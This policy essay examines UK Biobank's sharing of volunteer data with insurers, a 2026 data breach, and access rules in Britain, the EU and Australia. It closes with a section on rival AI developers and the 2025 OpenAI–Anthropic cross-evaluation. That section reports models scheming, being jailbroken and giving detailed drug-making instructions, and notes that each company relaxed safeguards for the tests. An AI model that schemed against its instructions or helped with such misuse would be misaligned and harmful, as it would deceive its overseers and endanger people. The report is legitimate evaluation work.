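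UK Biobank had good reason to be suspicious of companies' motives, because tobacco companies had used research on the genetics of lung cancer to draw attention away from smoking, even when the research was sound. Under the guidance, a company's motives could therefore count against a project that was plainly about health.

An insurer may use accurate findings to charge some people more or refuse them cover. Metcalf and Sadowski do not claim that insurers are as bad as tobacco companies, and they accept that insurers' main aim is not to manipulate public opinion. Insurers' conflict of interest is different, but it is just as good a reason to ask why they want the data.

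### Which companies got access

The Observer found that UK Biobank had approved several projects from the insurance sector between 2020 and 2023. The companies wanted to create digital tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease.

UK Biobank approved an application from ReMark International, an insurance consultancy, in December 2022. ReMark underwrites a million life insurance policies a year, and its clients include Legal & General and MetLife. It told UK Biobank it wanted to develop an algorithm to predict diseases and death. It planned to use hospital records and smartwatch data to study how lifestyle, mental health and biological measurements were related.

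Lydia.ai, a Canadian insurance technology company, wanted to give people "personalised and predictive health scores". The longer online version of the story also named Club Vita, which analyses life expectancy for pension schemes and insurers, and Flying Troika, a small AI company in California.

UK Biobank did not routinely publish which data each project received, and it declined to tell the Observer. Summaries on its website suggested that the companies had de-identified records of individual volunteers, covering diseases, lifestyle and biological measurements. No company received blood or other physical samples. Metcalf and Sadowski could not establish whether any of the companies had genetic data, and they argue that this uncertainty is a failure of oversight. Their argument is persuasive, since UK Biobank could have settled the question by publishing a list of the data fields it released.

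The ICO told the Observer that it was considering the matter. It appears not to have published a decision since then on whether the sharing was lawful.

### Could de-identified data still cause harm?

Rory Collins replied for UK Biobank on the day the story appeared. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023) quotes him as calling it "an extremely misleading account" of what volunteers had been told. BioNews notes that the story came a month after UK Biobank had written to every GP practice in England to ask for volunteers' records, and that the British Medical Association had not endorsed the letter.

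Metcalf and Sadowski write that Collins made three arguments in reply: the data were de-identified, volunteers had consented to commercial research, and the insurance projects were health-related research in the public interest. They add that Collins did not point to any significant factual error in the story.

De-identification does protect individual volunteers, because an insurer that cannot tell whose record it is reading cannot use it to raise that person's premium. UK Biobank stated in 2026 that it knew of no case of anyone re-identifying a volunteer without the volunteer's cooperation. Metcalf and Sadowski think it highly unlikely that insurers would try to re-identify volunteers, and the Observer did not suggest that insurers had used the data to make direct decisions about individual policies.

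However, de-identification does not answer the complaint about the old promise, which explicitly covered anonymised data.

It also does not protect people outside the study, who are Metcalf and Sadowski's main concern. An insurer could analyse volunteers' records, find that a certain pattern of movement often appears years before a disease, and build that pattern into a pricing model. It could then collect smartwatch data from its own customers, with their permission, and charge more to those who show the pattern. The insurer would not need to identify any volunteer to harm these customers, who may never have heard of UK Biobank and probably would not know why their premiums were high.

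Parts of this example already exist. In 2023 researchers using UK Biobank data reported that movement data from a wearable device could help predict Parkinson's disease up to seven years before diagnosis. Vitality, which runs insurance programmes around the world, already collects data from customers' Apple Watches. But Metcalf and Sadowski do not show that any insurer has applied the research to its customers' data. They establish that de-identified data can lead to this kind of harm, but not how often it does.

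The Parkinson's example also shows a limit of any ban on insurers. The researchers who did the study were not insurers, but UK Biobank requires all researchers to publish their findings, and insurers can read them. If UK Biobank refuses insurers access, they cannot use the detailed records to study questions that only an insurer would ask, such as which combination of habits best predicts an early claim, but they can still use what others discover. Only rules on how insurers set prices could prevent that, and a data holder does not make those rules.

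### What volunteers agreed to

Consent is UK Biobank's strongest argument. According to BioNews, Collins said that all participants had agreed to the use of their de-identified data by approved researchers "from all types of academic and commercial organisations". Insurers are commercial organisations, so on a literal reading the consent covers them.

In *Consent and its discontents*, Barn questions whether this is enough. Barn argues that volunteers probably saw the project mainly as research into disease and treatment. If they did not understand the full range of ways others could lawfully use their data, their consent may not have been meaningful. On this view, showing that a controversial project is in the public interest does not solve this problem.

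Thompson, Lyle and colleagues raise a similar concern in *The research relationship*, which includes a case study of UK Biobank. They warn that a data holder can focus so much on fitting a new activity to an old consent form that it overlooks how the activity fits with what participants understood.

Taken strictly, Barn's argument would rule out much useful work. UK Biobank asked for broad consent because nobody in 2006 could have described every study that researchers would want to do 20 years later. Measuring thousands of blood proteins hardly wrongs a volunteer who did not foresee it.

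But UK Biobank had foreseen that insurers might want to use its data. In 2002 it wrote a promise to reassure people who were worried about this. It could have added one sentence to the leaflet saying that insurers might now apply. Some people might then have refused to join, which is why the sentence mattered. The wording of the consent probably did cover insurers, but UK Biobank cannot fairly claim that volunteers knew this.

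### Was the insurers' research in the public interest?

Naomi Allen, UK Biobank's chief scientist, told the Observer that the companies employed genuine researchers who were studying "what impacts human health and longevity". This shows that the work was related to health, but UK Biobank also requires research to be in the public interest. *Apply for access* defines this as research whose results will probably improve people's health and wellbeing and do no harm, such as reinforcing stereotypes about particular groups. The test covers harm to people other than volunteers, so reviewers could consider people who might pay more for insurance.

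There is some case for giving insurers access. A good algorithm for predicting disease could help doctors as well as underwriters if the company published it in a usable form. A life insurer also gains when its customers live longer, because it collects premiums for longer and pays out later. Some insurers offer discounts to customers who exercise, which they argue makes people healthier.

Metcalf and Sadowski doubt this because many predictors of illness are hard to change. They list UK Biobank findings that link poor health or early death to unemployment, less education, isolation and a lack of nearby green space. One study linked poor air quality to illness even among people who ate plenty of vegetables. An insurer that priced these risks would charge its highest premiums to the people least able to reduce them.

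Insurers reply that they need detailed information to stay in business. If customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does, people who expect to claim will buy more cover, and premiums will rise for everyone. Metcalf and Sadowski point out that insurers have also warned of the danger of knowing too much about customers. Colm Holmes, then chief executive of the insurer Aviva, told a trade magazine that pricing each individual separately would leave some people with no need for insurance and others unable to get it. Holmes thought regulators would have to look at how insurers use data.

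These arguments are about how much insurers should know about their customers. They do not show that insurers need UK Biobank's data, and the companies' interest in staying solvent is different from the health benefit that UK Biobank's test requires. A project like ReMark's could pass that test if the company planned to publish a tool doctors could use, and should fail if its main product was a private pricing model. UK Biobank therefore needed to know what ReMark would do with the algorithm.

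### What the code on genetic testing covers

British insurers have accepted some limits on their use of genetic information. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a review of an agreement with the Association of British Insurers, sets them out. Insurers that follow the code will never require or pressure anyone to take a genetic test. Predictive tests estimate the risk of a disease in someone without symptoms. Insurers may ask for the result of only one, the test for Huntington's disease, and only if the person is applying for more than £500,000 of life insurance. Insurers have not asked to add another condition in over 20 years.

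The code also lets people withhold genetic results they learned only by taking part in research, and an insurer that receives such a result anyway will ignore it. A UK Biobank volunteer who applies for £300,000 of life cover therefore has little reason to fear that a British insurer will demand their genetic results.

None of these commitments prevents an insurer from using other people's de-identified records to learn about risk. They cover genetic test results, whereas ReMark wanted hospital records and smartwatch data. An insurer could follow the code and still charge more to customers whose sleep or exercise patterns resembled those of volunteers who fell ill.

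The code is also a British agreement, and several of the companies that used UK Biobank data were based abroad. Metcalf and Sadowski note that the main American law on genetic discrimination covers health insurance but lets life and disability insurers use genetic data. A model a company builds from British volunteers' data may therefore affect customers who have less protection than the volunteers.

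Insurers largely monitor themselves under the code by reporting disclosures and complaints to their own trade association. The UK government plans to gather more evidence on whether worries about insurance discourage people from joining research. That evidence would also help UK Biobank, since a data holder that relies on volunteers has to consider who might refuse to join if insurers can apply for access.

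### What the application form left out

An access committee can weigh a company's plans only if it knows about them. medConfidential's *Annex 4B* (2026) reports that UK Biobank's application form was three and a half pages long before 2025 and that the public version is now one page. Some applications to NHS England run to tens of pages. The new form includes an item for applicants to confirm that they intend to do health-related research, defined as research that ultimately aims to improve human health, and the possible answers are "Yes" and "Not sure".

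Besides the form, applicants give UK Biobank a summary of their research, in which it asks them to indicate whether the findings may be controversial. Its staff also look into the researchers' work history. But an applicant planning a commercial product can honestly answer "Yes" without mentioning the product. HSCIC also lacked information about commercial uses in 2014, when it could not tell medConfidential which of its data recipients sold insurance.

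medConfidential also questions how well UK Biobank checked applicants. It looked up Flying Troika, whose website listed finance and insurance among its services and claimed 13 offices, including ones in "Edinburg" and "Maimi". Company records showed two employees and a registered address at a house in California. Another business registered to the same applicant sold subscriptions to stock photos.

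UK Biobank says that applicants must work for a legitimate research organisation with a track record in health research, and it is hard to see how Flying Troika, a two-person company, met that standard. A company that small can still do good research, and nothing here shows that Flying Troika misused the data or used it for insurance work. medConfidential examined only four projects and considered one of them satisfactory, but four is far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

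Heliospect's case shows more clearly why the questions matter. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate a person's chance of developing a disease, or a trait such as their height. A laboratory can calculate similar scores from a few cells of an embryo, and parents having fertility treatment can use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

UK Biobank had approved Heliospect for research on genetic risk scores. In 2024, when the Guardian asked about the company's interest in embryo screening, Heliospect said that UK Biobank had not required it to disclose commercial applications. If that is right, Heliospect did not need to deceive anyone to get approval, and UK Biobank could approve the research as health-related without considering whether volunteers would accept the product.

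Barn cites embryo screening as one use that volunteers probably did not expect. UK Biobank has approved research into the genetics of height and cognitive ability, and fertility clinics have since used such research commercially. These traits are not diseases, and choosing an embryo for them does not treat anyone.

If UK Biobank had asked Heliospect about its plans, it could have refused access or approved the research on condition that the company did not use the scores to select embryos. Either choice would have had limited effect, because clinics can use scores that other researchers publish and a company can change its plans after approval. Asking directly is still worthwhile because a false answer gives the data holder a clear reason to end the company's access, whereas a company that was never asked has broken no rule by keeping quiet.

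### The 2025 ban on insurance companies

According to its *Participant newsletter 2024/25*, UK Biobank used to treat the few applicants from insurance companies like any others, because they might do valid health research. In January 2025, after hearing from UK Biobank's participant and ethics advisory groups, its Access Committee decided to stop approving applications from insurers.

The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Annex 4* that UK Biobank disclosed this only in a newsletter, and questions whether its practice has changed. It does not name any insurer that UK Biobank has approved since. The print edition, UK Biobank's *Annual Participant Newsletter*, carried the decision on page 19, in a passage about who can use the data. UK Biobank reports there that the vast majority of people who answered a survey about its communications always read the newsletter. But only 33,000 volunteers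 answered, and they are more likely than others to read it. UK Biobank had defended insurers' access in a public statement, so it should have announced the change just as publicly.

The wording of the ban also leaves a large gap. If UK Biobank reads "insurance companies" narrowly, ReMark (a consultancy), Lydia.ai (a technology company) and Club Vita (which sells analysis) could all apply again. The tobacco guidance was broader because it also covered researchers funded by the industry. UK Biobank could close the gap by asking every applicant whether it plans to use the results, or sell them to others, to price insurance or decide who can buy it. A rule based on purpose would still allow an insurer's scientists to study the causes of stroke.

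In the newsletter, UK Biobank did not mention insurance projects that it had already approved. The ban also would not have affected Heliospect, which was not an insurer. It covered only one unpopular kind of applicant, and a company with a different unpopular product could still get access to the data by describing only its research.

### Why so few volunteers withdrew

After the data breach of April 2026, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals by 22 May, about one in 2,700 of the 425,000 volunteers it could contact. There were 31 withdrawals after the stories about insurers and 166 after the reports about researchers in China. None of the disputes caused a mass departure, which matters because the study depends on keeping its volunteers.

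They are much weaker evidence that volunteers approved of what UK Biobank had done, because many may not have known about it. The figure for insurers followed stories in the Observer and the Guardian, which most volunteers probably did not read. In 2026 UK Biobank tried to email or write to everyone it could reach, and a second wave of enquiries began when the emails went out. The counts after the two events therefore cannot show which one volunteers minded more.

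The 2026 figure was also incomplete. Of the 276 people who had asked to withdraw from UK Biobank, 109 had not yet confirmed their decision and only nine had changed their minds. Of the 217 people who asked by email, 146 had confirmed, compared with 12 of the 59 who asked by telephone. Some of those who had not confirmed may have decided to stay, while others may still have wanted to withdraw but not completed the process.

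Volunteers who object to insurers also cannot withhold their data only from companies, just as patients under care.data could not. They can ask UK Biobank to stop contacting them, or they can end all future use of their data and samples. UK Biobank's volunteers had given time and blood to help research, so they had more reason than the care.data patients to stay despite an objection.

A volunteer who withdraws also cannot take back what a company has already learned. Someone who reads about a project three years after its approval may reasonably conclude that leaving would hurt other researchers more than the insurer.

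Some of the people affected cannot withdraw. About 57,000 volunteers have died since joining, and the agreement allows UK Biobank to keep using their data. It has no valid contact details for another 9,000, who could still leave if they heard the news. People who never joined have no data to withdraw, though Metcalf and Sadowski argue that they might pay more because of what an insurer learned from someone else's records.

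Data holders that want to know what their volunteers think should ask them. UK Biobank's Access Committee consulted its ethics advisers and the 18-member Participant Advisory Group before it reversed its policy and banned insurance companies, even though only 31 volunteers had left over the issue. UK Biobank has not published the group's advice, and a group that small cannot represent half a million volunteers. A survey that described real projects and named the companies behind them would give UK Biobank better evidence of volunteers' views than either the group or the withdrawal figures.

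## What the rules say about companies in 2025 and 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its volunteers' data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace that Alibaba owns. UK Biobank closed its analysis platform within days and kept it closed for at least six months. Britain and the European Union were already changing their rules on who may use personal data for research, and those rules differ widely in how they treat companies.

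### How the data left UK Biobank

Staff searched Xianyu and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. According to UK Biobank, most offered help with analysis or summary results that anyone could download for free. Three offered records of individual volunteers, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000. UK Biobank believes the sellers made no sales from these listings before Alibaba removed them, although a UK Biobank contractor did obtain an extract from one.

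The sellers could download the data without breaking into the platform. UK Biobank had blocked downloads of its own data files, but a user could open a file of volunteers' records, modify it and save it as a new one. The platform then treated the new file as the user's own results, and nobody checked results before users downloaded them.

The two people who got in through a registered researcher's account were a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, according to the lead researchers there.

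The other case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed volunteer codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when that project's lead researcher obtained the dataset from the seller, UK Biobank traced it to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the first two hospitals and said it might reconsider after its investigation. By June it had written to the Shanghai hospital but had not announced a ban.

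Ian Murray, the minister who announced the breach to MPs on 23 April, said it was not a leak. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation". Nobody had hacked the system, as he said, but he also said that downloading the source data broke the terms of use, which makes it hard to call the download legitimate. It later emerged that two of the people involved had no permission to use the platform.

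In March, a month before the breach, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) noted that the platform seemed to have no output checking. In 2025, UK Biobank had agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it could check what users took out. That was a reasonable precaution, but the hospital diagnoses already on the platform were sensitive too, and researchers kept using them without the check.

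### Would a rule about companies have helped?

All the applicants in these cases were hospitals, so a ban on companies would not have kept any of them out. But three cases are too few to compare companies with other applicants, so they don't show that companies are safer. In 2019, 12% of UK Biobank's registered researchers worked in industry. If people in industry were as likely as everyone else to be behind a breach, three unrelated cases would include none of them about two times in three (0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68).

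The breach shows that a person can have a financial motive even when the applicant is a public institution. An access committee that asks whether a hospital stands to profit will not learn that a student there needs money. UK Biobank's committee did not know who the sellers were working for or who stood to benefit.

A company may also get data without applying. On 25 April another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese business that offers training in medical data analysis, of using volunteers' records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the informant's sample to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It told the university to have the data removed and explain its relationship with the business. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, a rule about applicants would not have covered MUMDATA,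 because the applicant was a university.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the main concern was the unauthorised movement of data after approval, not commercial involvement or international collaboration in themselves. Inoue therefore wants data holders to supervise projects for as long as they run. This explains the breach well, but it doesn't cover the dispute over insurers, who did what UK Biobank had approved. Closer supervision would have shown that the insurers were following the rules, but people objected to the rules themselves.

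### The review and the slow reopening

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee made nine recommendations in June. The most urgent was an airlock, a check on every file before it leaves the platform. Staff would check files by hand until an automated system took over in early 2027. The committee also wanted UK Biobank to recover or delete data that researchers had downloaded in earlier years, and to audit the riskiest cases. It called for a full review of how UK Biobank approves and monitors applicants, including whether to punish misconduct more severely.

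Other recommendations dealt with UK Biobank's own organisation. It should commission an outside security review, create a dedicated security team, and tell its board about serious incidents within 24 hours. In April, the full board heard about the listings only after a week. UK Biobank should also be able to contact every volunteer on the same day, pay for independent research on how easily someone could re-identify a volunteer, and reconsider how much risk it is willing to take.

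These are sensible measures, but the committee was not well placed to judge UK Biobank's past decisions. According to UK Biobank, the committee consisted of three of its own trustees, two outside members of its Information Governance Committee and an independent cyber security expert. One of the trustees chaired the Access Committee, whose procedures the review criticised. Partridge, who reviewed the sale of hospital records in 2014, was also an insider, but PwC's auditors tested hundreds of individual releases for Partridge's review.

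medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) disputes the committee's description of its own work as "forensic" and compares the report unfavourably with Partridge's. The criticism seems fair about who took the data, because the committee relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and had little opportunity to verify them. Staff were still reviewing the platform's logs from mid-2024 onwards, so nobody yet knew how many other users had exported records in the same way. The explanation of how the data got out is more reliable, since UK Biobank runs the platform and could examine it directly.

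Researchers expected to return in September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told them they would not be able to download any results at first and all projects would get six extra months. Only institutions that had completed their training, filed their annual reports and confirmed they had deleted old data would regain access. This gives the deletion rule some force, because an institution that ignores it now loses access for all its researchers. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts had to confirm the platform was secure and the public bodies that supply health records had to agree.

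The platform had not reopened by the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that it had passed its security check by 22 October, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. UK Biobank also planned to check the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions more thoroughly. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", which suggests that the reopening is under way or close.

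In April, UK Biobank closed the applications it was considering. The applicants must apply again, and UK Biobank aims to accept new projects from late 2026. It does not appear to have published the results of its access review, so companies can't yet know whether it will ask them more about their commercial plans, or whether its ban on insurers will also cover consultancies that work for insurers.

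### Six sets of rules

Some of the rules in this table govern who can get data from a particular source, while the British data protection rules govern what an organisation may do with personal data it holds.

| Rules | Who may apply | Barred purposes | What applicants must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank's access test | researchers at genuine research organisations, except insurance companies | anything but health research in the public interest | research plans and relevant experience | UK Biobank staff, and a sub-committee for contentious cases |
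| UK guidance on human genomic data, July 2026 | users whom the data holder approves, with particular questions for those abroad | for the data holder to judge under the Five Safes | enough to judge the project, the people and their location | each government-funded data holder |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and draft ICO guidance | no application: covers companies and public bodies alike | most decisions about the people in the data, and uses likely to cause them serious harm | privacy information, at least in public | the organisation itself, with the ICO as regulator |
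| European Health Data Space | any person or organisation | harmful decisions about people, including on insurance; marketing; harmful products | identity, purpose, expected benefit and safeguards; later, the results | a national health data access body |
| Australia's My Health Record framework | organisations based in Australia, except insurers | solely commercial uses | purpose and expected public benefit | a governance board |
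| Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | researchers at non-profit or public-interest research organisations who are independent from commercial interests | anything but research on systemic risks in the EU | funding; later, the results | a national regulator |

Staff at UK Biobank handle routine applications and, according to the Yale School of Public Health guide to applying, send those that raise unusual, contentious, ethical or legal issues to an Access Sub-Committee. A company's plans therefore get a careful look only if staff notice something contentious in them, which is hard if the applicant has described only the research.

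### Britain: where applicants are and what counts as research

The UK government promised new guidance on the control of research data in its *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026), on the day it announced the breach. The Department of Health and Social Care published the guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on 2 July. It covers data holders that receive government funding, and sets out how the government expects them to decide on applications and what security to require. *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which regulates health research in England, identifies secure environments, controls on international access and the Five Safes as the guidance's main elements.

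The guidance sorts applicants partly by who they are, with special attention to those from outside the UK. Screening by location would have flagged the hospitals in the April breach, whereas screening by commercial status would not. But screening by location would also have flagged many foreign researchers who had done nothing wrong. It would have missed careless researchers in the UK, who can make the same mistakes as researchers abroad. In March, for example, the Guardian reported that volunteers' data had appeared online. Murray told MPs that this happened because journals ask for source data to prevent fraud, and researchers had included UK Biobank's.

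The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is much more favourable to companies. According to Privacy Laws & Business (2026), it defines scientific research to include any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, "whether carried out as a commercial or non-commercial activity". The definition took effect in February 2026, and it matters because data protection law gives research special treatment. For research, an organisation can reuse data it collected for another purpose without assessing whether the two purposes are compatible, and can keep the data indefinitely. It need not tell people individually about the reuse if that would take disproportionate effort, though the ICO expects it to publish the information instead.

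The ICO's draft guidance, on which it consulted from February to May, proposes four tests for what counts as research, because companies might be tempted to call almost anything research. The work must aim to improve science or technology for the whole field, begin with a real scientific or technical uncertainty, follow a sound and ethical method, and produce results that can be used outside the organisation that did it.

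A drug company that compares the side effects of two treatments should pass easily. An insurer that wants to know which customers will claim early will find it harder. If it only wants to know what to charge, the uncertainty is commercial, and the ICO says commercial uncertainty is not enough on its own. If it asks which sleep patterns precede a stroke, the question is scientific, but a model that only the insurer can use would probably fail the last test.

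However, the ICO does not strictly require publication. A company could argue that its results would be useful to others and then never share them, so this test is weaker than UK Biobank's duty to publish.

The Act also bars organisations from using research data to make decisions about the people in the data, except in approved medical research. This protects a volunteer whose records an insurer holds. It does less for a customer who never took part, because the insurer could learn a pattern from volunteers' records and apply it to the customer's smartwatch data.

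In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, proposed a stricter definition of scientific research. Its draft guidelines list six factors, including transparency, independence and a contribution to society's knowledge and wellbeing. Research for profit can qualify, but a company's internal analysis for marketing would not. The same company project may therefore count as scientific research in Britain but not in the EU.

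None of this gives a company a right to anyone's data. UK Biobank can still refuse an insurer whose project meets all four of the ICO's tests.

### The European Health Data Space: anyone may apply

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, will require hospitals and companies that hold health data to make them available for research across the member states. A public health data access body in each country will decide on applications. Most of the law's rules on research access apply from March 2029.

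Companies can apply to use the data for research and product development, including training and testing AI systems, on the same terms as universities. Only public bodies can use the data for some other purposes, such as official statistics and policymaking. Applicants must explain who they are, what they will do with the data and what benefit they expect. Users work in a secure environment, may take out only anonymous results, and must publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

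Article 54 of the law prohibits anyone from using the data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance, raising their premiums or offering them worse loan terms. It also prohibits using the data for marketing or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. The ban on insurance decisions covers groups as well as individuals, so it arguably protects the customer with the smartwatch, whom the British rules do not protect.

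Suppose a life insurer wants to find out which sleep patterns precede a stroke. UK Biobank and the Australian scheme would refuse it because it is an insurer. A European access body could approve the study, provided the insurer published its findings and did not use the data in its pricing. If the insurer did use the data to set premiums, it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the access body could exclude it for up to five years.

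A fine of that size would worry any insurer, but someone has to detect the breach first. The access body can see what the insurer's scientists do in the secure environment, but not why the pricing department changed a formula two years later. Other insurers can also read the findings once they are published, and it is doubtful whether the ban covers companies that never held a permit.

Under the law, the access body also decides on requests in which the data holder has a stake. A drug company that holds trial data can object that a request would expose its trade secrets, but the access body decides whether the risk is serious enough to refuse. On Vivli, the drug company can make that decision itself. Similarly, a hospital that hopes to benefit from an app, as the Royal Free did, would not approve the developer's research application itself.

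### Australia: no insurers

My Health Record is Australia's national system of online patient records. The government's 2018 framework for using the records in research lets any organisations based in Australia except insurers apply. Drug companies and technology firms can apply, but the governance board cannot approve a use that is solely commercial. The My Health Records Act bars insurers and employers from using a person's record in decisions about insurance or jobs.

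The framework therefore applies an applicant rule to insurers, the least trusted industry, and a purpose rule to everyone else. The purpose rule is as easy to satisfy on paper as the English rule of 2014, and the applicant rule makes up for this only with insurers.

The Australian experience gives limited support to the argument that such a ban reassures the public. The government announced its ban in May 2018, before people had to decide whether to stay in the system, yet by early 2019 about 2.5 million people, roughly one in ten, had opted out. Many were worried about hackers or police access, and more might have left without the ban, but it clearly did not settle the argument over whether people could trust the system with their records.

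### The Digital Services Act and industry funding

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms, such as TikTok and Facebook. The research must help people understand the systemic risks that platforms create in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, or assess what platforms do about those risks. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether the researchers qualify.

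These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be "independent from commercial interests", disclose who funds the research and publish the results free of charge. The Act takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law. That definition covers universities and other bodies that do research on a non-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It excludes any body whose results are available on a preferential basis to a company with decisive influence over that body.

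The Act's requirement that researchers be "independent from commercial interests" probably does not exclude everyone who takes company money. The Act also requires researchers to disclose their funding, which would make little sense if any company money disqualified them. The European Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, tie the condition to commercial interests relevant to the particular project. A stricter reading could disqualify many European universities, since most large ones take some money from industry.

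A psychologist at a Dutch university might want to study how often TikTok recommends dieting videos to teenagers. The university's medical school runs trials for drug companies, but that money is unrelated to the study and should not count against it. The regulator has much more reason to worry if Meta pays for the project, because Meta owns Instagram and would gain from a finding that TikTok is worse. A grant from TikTok would also be a concern, because TikTok would gain from a finding that it rarely recommends these videos.

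Even then, the terms of the grant should matter. A company that pays into a general fund and has no say over the study has less influence than one that chooses the question, sees the results first or can stop the psychologist from publishing. An applicant funded by the second kind of company is hard to call independent, even with a university address and a fully disclosed grant. Cases in between are harder, such as a researcher who is free to publish but hopes the company will renew the grant. No court appears to have ruled on when company funding means a researcher is no longer independent, so regulators will have to decide case by case.

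The condition excludes a company's own scientists, no matter how useful their study would be. A marketing firm with skilled data analysts cannot qualify by promising to study teenagers' wellbeing and publish everything. By contrast, the same firm could apply for patients' records under the European Health Data Space.

There are two good reasons for the difference. Researchers using Article 40 often investigate whether a company is causing harm, so conflicts of interest are a more serious problem than in most medical research. The platform's data may also reveal how its business works, which would be valuable to competitors. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would threaten its security or trade secrets, but it cannot simply refuse.

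Platforms have more control over a second route, which covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at non-profit bodies outside universities can also use this route, and they apply to the platform itself. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A data holder that wants to avoid scrutiny can use the checks on applicants to keep critics out.

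### The case for judging applicants

Applicant rules are most useful when a data holder can't see what happens after it grants access. The holder can check whether a company sells insurance before handing over any records, but it is far less likely to discover that the company's actuaries read an internal report and adjusted a formula. When the harmful use is also the applicant's main business, a promise to avoid it is hard for employees to keep.

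These rules also depend less on what applicants write. An insurer cannot get around a ban on insurers by writing a better research summary. As of 2019, UK Biobank had approved 99% of applications for data alone, which may mean that unsuitable applicants rarely applied or that its purpose test was easy to pass on paper.

Excluding an industry may prevent little research if others can do the same studies. A university can study sleep and strokes, for example, and an insurer with a good question can suggest it to the university. But the exclusion works only if it also covers consultancies and other firms that act for the industry, and UK Biobank's ban may not cover them.

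### The case for judging purposes

A purpose rule forbids a harmful use regardless of who the applicant is. A data broker, a university spin-out and an insurer can all build the same pricing tool, and a customer who pays more because of it is harmed equally whoever built it. Companies also merge, change their names and set up subsidiaries, so a list of excluded applicants goes out of date sooner than a list of prohibited uses.

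Prohibiting specific uses of the data, such as insurance pricing, instead of excluding companies also preserves research that patients may want. The people Ipsos MORI surveyed were about as willing to let a drug company check a medicine for side effects as to let a regulator do it, and a rule against companies would have prevented that work.

The main objection concerns enforcement, and the European Health Data Space is the most serious attempt so far to address it. It combines a list of prohibited uses with a secure environment, a duty to publish and large fines, and it takes decisions about access away from data holders with a stake in them. Nobody will know how well this works until companies start using the data in 2029.

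For health records, it is better to start with a rule that prohibits certain uses for every applicant, and to exclude only applicants whose ordinary business is a prohibited use and firms working on their behalf. Every applicant should also have to say what it plans to sell and to whom. UK Biobank could add this question to its form before it accepts new applications.

The argument changes when research is meant to check a company's conduct. A drug company's interest in a new treatment can lead to useful work that others can test. But a platform's competitor has a reason to exaggerate the platform's faults, and a researcher who depends on the platform has a reason to overlook them. The value of such research depends partly on the researcher's independence, which a list of permitted purposes can't ensure.

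## Rival AI developers asking for access to model weights

The rules for access to health records suit rival AI developers poorly. Their ordinary business is building competing models, which is the use the holder of the weights most wants to prevent, and they may gain if their studies make the other company's model look unsafe. But they also employ many of the people who know how to test whether a model is dangerous. No public scheme lets a rival apply to study a model's weights, so any conclusion about who should get access has to be drawn from rules written for other data. Rivals do already test, buy, host and copy one another's models, which gives some evidence of how they behave.

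### The cross-evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI used Anthropic's public interface, so it had black-box access and never handled the weights. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have blocked the tests.

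OpenAI found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to talk them out of it. In one test, both Claude models and o3 always kept secret a password hidden in their instructions. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or covertly working against their instructions.

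Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models and rated o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a reason to make the other look bad, but neither seems to have done so. OpenAI ranked Claude first on some tests, and Anthropic praised o3. However, each knew that the other was also about to publish, so an unfair report would have led to one in return. A rival that tests a competitor without being tested itself has less reason to be fair.

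Honest mistakes can also favour one side. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader made errors, and once OpenAI took these into account, the Claude models did about as well as o3. In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its own testers had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which probably made Claude look better. OpenAI disclosed both problems, but a less scrupulous rival could have hidden them, and readers would have had no way to tell.

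The exercise also offers some evidence that rivals know things a developer doesn't. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tested situations outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower. In return, OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, and it published extracts. A year later, developers were treating such reasoning as one of the main things to hide from one another.

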